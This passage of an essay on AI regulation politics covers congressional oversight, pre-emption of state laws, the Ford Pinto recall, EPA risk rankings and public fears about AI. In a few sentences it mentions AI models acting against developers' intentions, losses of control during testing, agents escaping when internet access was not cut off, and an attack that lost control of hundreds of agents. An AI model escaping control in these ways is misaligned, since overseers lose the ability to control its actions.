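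A company's donation doesn't make the people it helps to organise insincere. Most Americans wanted more regulation, and if ten of them contact a lawmaker because of an advertisement Public First paid for, the lawmaker has still heard from ten real constituents. But the campaign for enforcement would be vulnerable if Anthropic became the target, because a group that relies on one developer's money might hesitate to call for an investigation of that developer, and the public would have trouble telling whether it had held back. Public First could reduce this worry by finding more donors and publishing their names. It would also help to know whether its supporters kept calling legislators in a year when the network spent nothing.

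### What the new Congress can change

Democrats take control in January 2027, but they will share power with President Trump, who said before the election that he would "veto everything" they sent him. He has since said he might work with them on healthcare. Without him, they can mostly just ask questions and refuse.

| What Congress might do | Agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Hold hearings and subpoena records | A committee or its chair |
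| Refuse to pre-empt state AI laws | A majority in either house |
| Reject a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission | A majority of the Senate |
| Pass most laws | A House majority, usually 60 senators, and the president |
| Override a veto | Two thirds of both houses |

Ending a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority of senators delay a bill indefinitely, takes 60 votes. Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 more House members and 11 more senators.

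Legal 500 reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents and cases of misalignment within 48 hours of detecting them. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. The request could also cover events outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, such as OpenAI's losses of control during testing.

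When the committee leaders made the request, they were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer. From January, the new chairs can demand records by subpoena. That would help them investigate incidents that have already happened, but a lasting duty to report future ones requires a law. If a company defied a subpoena, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute it for contempt of Congress, and it might decline because it is challenging state AI laws on Trump's behalf. The House can sue to enforce the subpoena itself, but the case could outlast the public's interest in the incident.

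Hearings can still affect enforcement by others. Jones Walker advises companies that they could also use the records a committee might request to answer questions from state attorneys general, private litigants and customers. An executive who testifies that a model passed a safety test gives state investigators a public statement to check. Legislators then alert enforcers, the reverse of the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described.

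AI will have to compete for the committees' time. WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* describes plans for a "flurry of investigations", including one into how Trump and his family have grown richer since he returned to office. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat, wants the party to spend three quarters of its time on the cost of living. If party leaders share his view of what voters care about, they could easily put off an inquiry into skipped safety tests.

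Congress's power over spending may matter more than its hearings. Jones Walker lists things a budget could fund or restrict, including technical staff at NIST (the federal standards institute), FTC enforcement, and the administration's lawsuits against state AI laws. Like other bills, a spending bill needs the president's signature and usually 60 Senate votes. But both sides eventually have to agree on one, because agencies begin to shut down when their money runs out. Democrats can therefore bargain for AI inspectors in a way they can't with a separate safety bill, though they would also be bargaining for health subsidies and much else that their voters rank higher.

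Democratic control of Congress makes broad federal pre-emption of state AI laws much less likely, according to Jones Walker and Legal 500. State laws stay in force if Congress and the president deadlock, and Levin described a deadlock in which Democrats won't pass a law that overrides the states and Trump won't sign one that leaves state laws in place.

A narrower bargain could be worse for them. Swarztrauber thinks Congress might accept pre-emption limited to safety testing, the area SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give the largest developers a single national standard with independent audits and incident reporting. As written, it is stricter than California's law. Whether it led to more enforcement would depend on who enforced it, their budget, and whether state attorneys general could still act when a federal agency chose not to.

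The outgoing Congress could also reopen the question before January. It returned on 9 November, and government funding expires on 11 December. Jones Walker warns that supporters of pre-emption, having failed to pass it separately, have put it into bills that Congress has to pass. The members voting on such a bill would include some who have just lost their seats and no longer have to fear their constituents.

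Legal 500 expects no comprehensive federal legislation before the 2028 presidential election unless there is a major AI incident. Until then, voters will influence enforcement mainly through the states. Colorado and Texas, where the attorney general enforces the state's AI law, are among the states about to get a new attorney general, who may have different priorities. The state budgets written in 2027 will also show whether legislators took November's vote as a reason to hire people who can check a developer's safety tests or only as a reason to block data centres.

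## Whether public pressure targets the right dangers

Voters who limit data centres pressure officials without asking anyone to inspect an AI model. Breyer and other defenders of expert regulation worry that a mobilised public often pushes officials to address the wrong danger. Critics of public alarm often cite the fires in the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car.

### An article and a recall

Ford began making the Pinto in 1970 and put its fuel tank behind the rear axle. A rear-end collision could push the tank against sharp bolts and puncture it. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall the car. The regulator decided it had too little evidence to investigate.

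Three years later, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap. The magazine reported that Ford had crashed 11 cars at an average of 31 miles per hour before production began, and that only three fuel tanks survived. Ford had added protection to all three of those cars, in one case a plastic baffle that cost a dollar. The magazine estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death. It also said Ford had refused to spend $11 a car on safer tanks because an internal analysis valued a human life at $200,000.

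Campaigners petitioned NHTSA again, and this time it investigated. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $127.8 million in a case brought by the victims of a Pinto fire, although the judge later cut most of the award. On 8 May NHTSA told Ford it had made an initial finding of a safety defect.

Ford announced a recall in June, though the recall papers, which NHTSA (2011) later placed in a public file, show that it still disagreed with the finding. Ford estimated that the recall covered 1.4 million Pintos and Mercury Bobcats, a similar model. Dealers were to fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield in front of the tank, much like the baffle that had worked in the early test. The job took less than an hour. In its instructions to dealers, Ford acknowledged that bad publicity had worried customers.

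NHTSA had turned down a recall of the Ford Pinto in 1974, so public attention probably helped change its decision. But more people had died in Pintos by 1977, which gave the regulator more evidence, and the jury's verdict gave Ford its own reason to settle the matter.

### Was the Pinto unusually dangerous?

The death toll reported in Mother Jones was far too high. NHTSA's investigators identified 27 deaths in Pintos that had leaked fuel or caught fire after a rear-end collision. They may have missed some, but they would have had to miss about 19 in 20 deaths for the magazine to be right.

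In "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz compared the Pinto with other small cars on deaths in all types of crashes.

| Car | Deaths a year per million cars, average of 1975 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| Chevrolet Vega | 299 |
| Ford Pinto | 310 |
| Toyota Corolla | 313 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 374 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 405 |

Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of the cars on American roads in those years and were in 1.9 per cent of the fatal crashes involving a fire. The writer Malcolm Gladwell later used this record to argue that the public had misjudged the car. According to Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015), he thinks people regard a car as either faulty or not, while engineers expect every design to involve compromises.

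But the overall death rate can't show whether the fuel tank was safe. Twenty-seven deaths in about seven years is roughly four a year among one or two million cars, or a few per million. If a bad tank doubled that risk, it would raise the Pinto's overall death rate by only about 1 per cent. The Pinto was otherwise an ordinary small car, but Schwartz himself thought that it did somewhat worse than its rivals in rear-end fires, which are rare.

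### What the cost memo calculated

Ford wrote the famous memo associated with the Pinto in 1973, when the car was already on sale, to oppose a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. The memo covered all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, rather than the Pinto specifically.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
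| Serious burns avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The memo covered more vehicles than the roughly two million Pintos on the road in 1977, so it concerned more than the Pinto. Ford took the value of a life, $200,725, from an NHTSA estimate. Mother Jones itself reported that Ford had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation, so it was not secret from the government.

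Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, criticised Gladwell for leaving the memo out. It said Ford had found that paying death and injury claims would cost less than fixing the car. But the memo estimated the cost of deaths and injuries to society as a whole, not what Ford would pay in court.

Ford's critics could have made the better objection that the memo valued a life too low. With the other figures unchanged, the $11 improvement would have been worth its cost if a life were valued at about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million, so Ford reached the wrong answer by the government's current standard.

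People misread the memo, but that doesn't clear Ford over the Pinto. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld the verdict against the company after considering its crash tests and the cost of possible repairs. There was evidence that repairs costing about $15 a car would have protected the fuel tank in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The court concluded that Ford had weighed lives against profits.

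Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, use original documents and interviews to argue that no one at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car. They conclude that the Pinto resulted from separate parts of the company doing their routine work. If they are right, the public's anger at a few supposedly callous executives was misdirected, and replacing them might have changed little. Campaigners could make the same mistake by blaming an AI developer's executives if its agents escaped because one team assumed another had cut off internet access.

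### Whether the recall was justified anyway

NHTSA can find a safety defect in a car that is no worse than its rivals. Lee and Ermann report that the agency tested the Ford Pinto under severe conditions. It weighted the front of a large car so that the car would slide under the Pinto, and left the headlights on as a source of ignition. Other small cars might have failed too. An NHTSA official defended singling out the Pinto by comparing Ford to a shoplifter who complains that his friends got away with it.

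The recall may not have been worth the money by the government's figures at the time. If each repair cost $20 and the campaign saved two lives a year for five years, Ford would have spent $28 million to save ten lives, or $2.8 million each. That is about ten times the regulator's value for a life, which Mother Jones put at $278,000 after inflation. The repair cost and the number of lives are guesses, and the calculation leaves out people who survived with terrible burns, but it suggests that an agency guided only by such figures might not have acted.

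There is still a good case for the recall. The public was wrong about the death toll and the memo, but it was right that the tank needed fixing. The danger was specific, Ford knew how to reduce it, and the repair was simple. Delay was also dangerous. In August 1978, after Ford had announced the recall but before dealers were ready to begin repairs, three teenagers in Indiana died when a van hit their Pinto from behind.

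Meanwhile, experts had slowly produced a broader remedy, a federal standard that required all new cars to pass a rear-impact test from the 1977 model year. Mother Jones said Ford had fought the standard for eight years. It protected buyers of every make but did nothing for people who already owned a Pinto.

### The EPA compares its own priorities

The Pinto is one case, chosen because it became famous. The EPA looked for the same problem across its whole programme in "Unfinished Business" (1987). About 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other illness, harm to nature, and losses such as damaged crops and buildings. They then compared the rankings with the agency's effort and with opinion polls.

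Hazardous waste sites worried the public greatly and took up much of the EPA's time, but the specialists mostly rated the remaining risk as medium or low. They considered radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, a serious cause of cancer, and they ranked global warming high for its likely damage to nature. Neither got much attention from the public or the agency. Overall, the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the specialists' estimates of risk.

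This supports the complaint about misdirection, especially since the specialists were well ahead of the public on global warming. But the specialists had poor data for many problems and relied heavily on judgement. They also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a danger could rank low because the agency had worked hard on it. The agency put little effort into some serious risks because other agencies were responsible for them. Dangers at work, for example, were mainly OSHA's job.

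The match between polls and regulators' priorities doesn't prove that public opinion set those priorities. Congress wrote the laws and budgets, and an expensive clean-up can itself make people worry about waste. But if public opinion did set the priorities, the study is also evidence that regulators neglect dangers the public ignores.

### Different values or mistaken facts

Experts and the public may disagree about a danger without either side being mistaken. In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed expected deaths. Laypeople also considered how much they dreaded a danger, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether the people exposed had any control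 over it.

Suppose skiing and fumes from a factory each kill ten people a year. The skiers chose the risk and enjoyed the sport, whereas the factory's neighbours never agreed to breathe its fumes and may have gained nothing from it. A person can reasonably want the government to deal with the factory first, even knowing that the death tolls are equal. "Unfinished Business" deliberately left considerations such as consent and benefit out of its rankings.

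Consent also matters in the Pinto case. Gaynell Gavin, a writer who once owned one, learned of the added danger from her mother more than three years after a crash destroyed her car. A buyer might reasonably accept a slightly greater risk of fire for a cheaper car, but only if she knows about the risk. The comparison with other small cars doesn't resolve Gavin's complaint, because their makers may not have warned buyers either.

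However, someone who believed that 500 people had burned to death in Pintos was wrong, whatever she thought about consent. Officials can respect the public's reasons for caring about a danger and still check the facts, roughly as Kuran and Sunstein proposed for availability cascades.

### What people fear from AI

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents chose regulations aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points. The preference held for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. Left-right ideology made no difference to respondents' choices.

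People who support AI safety may have different dangers in mind. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 77 per cent of Americans worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 per cent about the electricity it needs. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that they worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job losses. Only 36 per cent were concerned about losing control of AI.

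In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. The frontier safety laws cover almost none of the harms that most moved people to act.

| Harm | Willingness to act, on an index up to 100 | Do the American frontier safety laws cover it? |
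|---|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 | No |
| Lost jobs | 58 | No |
| Damage to human relationships | 38 | No |
| Human extinction | 14 | Some possible causes, such as weapons and loss of control |

The low score for extinction is surprising given Slovic's work, since extinction would be dreadful, uncontrollable and imposed without consent. People may find it hard to believe, or see nothing they could do about it. The trial and the Seismic survey also came before the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

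Public concern about children's safety can rise quickly. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in written answers during the week the scandal over Grok's sexual images peaked. The frontier laws don't cover most such harms, but California has a separate law on companion chatbots, and attorneys general can use consumer protection law. A danger missing from SB 53 may therefore fall under another law or agency, just as workplace dangers were the responsibility of an agency other than the EPA.

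But the attorney general's office has to enforce all these laws. If voters demand action on chatbots, the office may move its few technical investigators from model testing to child safety. That may be justified, since chatbots are harming some children now, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely an AI catastrophe is. However, public pressure will tend to favour the chatbot case even when an inspection would do more good, because reporters can interview a harmed child's parents, while a catastrophe that an inspection prevented has no victims to interview.

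### Data centres and talk of extinction

People worried about catastrophe have reason to be disappointed by the campaign against data centres. By early 2026, campaigners counted more than 800 local groups opposing projects in 49 states. PauseAI's largest protest so far, held in London in February, drew about 300 people. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march, but the movement against data centres is still the larger of the two.

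Stopping a data centre may protect a town's water or electricity supply, but it doesn't make an AI company test its next model, and the company can often build elsewhere. If enough towns refused data centres, the shortage of computing power might slow the whole industry, which some safety campaigners would welcome. But a company short of computing power might do less safety testing, because tests use the same chips as training.

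Critics of the AI companies make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (September 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says the industry is again discussing threats to humanity's survival at the expense of present dangers. She points out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. In her view, companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, data centres or their own hacking incidents.

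The companies deny being cynical. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. But Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from that centre.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety group, fears the catastrophes that Shoker considers a distraction. But he also distrusts the companies' warnings because he thinks they use up political will that could have produced something useful. The two critics disagree about which danger matters most but agree that the companies benefit from setting the agenda.

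Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms, in an experiment that showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger simply displaces worry about the other. It doesn't answer Shoker's complaint about the public agenda, because it is harder for a Senate committee to cover two dangers in one hearing than for a person to worry about both.

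Present and future dangers are also harder to separate than either side's slogans suggest. The Hugging Face attack was both a crime against a company and a loss of control over hundreds of agents. People who care only about present harms could support the same inspection of OpenAI's tests as people who care only about catastrophe.

### From local grievances to technical rules

Some campaigners think anger at data centres will eventually help make AI models safer. In their view, people join a movement because of a danger they can see, learn more about the industry, and later support rules they would never have marched for. Experts can then write those rules, while public pressure makes them hard for politicians to ignore.

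Car safety offers the best historical support for the idea that public pressure can help even if it targets the wrong danger. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) became famous for attacking one car, the Chevrolet Corvair. The following year, Congress created a system of federal safety standards for all cars, which led to the rear-impact test that Ford resisted. In 1972 NHTSA concluded that the Corvair handled at least as well as some similar cars of its time. Public anger about the Corvair may have been misplaced, but it helped create a regulator that made all cars safer.

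Britain's Online Safety Act is a more recent example. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign helped build support for the Act, though ministers were already planning to regulate the internet before he went public in 2019. The Act makes companies assess many kinds of risk and lets Ofcom fine them. The government has since moved to extend it to AI chatbots, but even that extension deals with harms that parents can see.

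AI politics in the United States offers weaker evidence that concrete grievances lead to technical rules. Senator Hawley began investigating Meta's chatbots in August 2025, and the next month he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal testing. But the two senators had already proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, so concern about the chatbots may not have prompted the bill.

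The people who joined Nader's campaign wanted safer cars, and federal standards made cars safer. Many opponents of data centres want cheap electricity, clean water or a quiet street. An AI developer may satisfy them by building its own power station or moving to another county, without changing how it tests its models.
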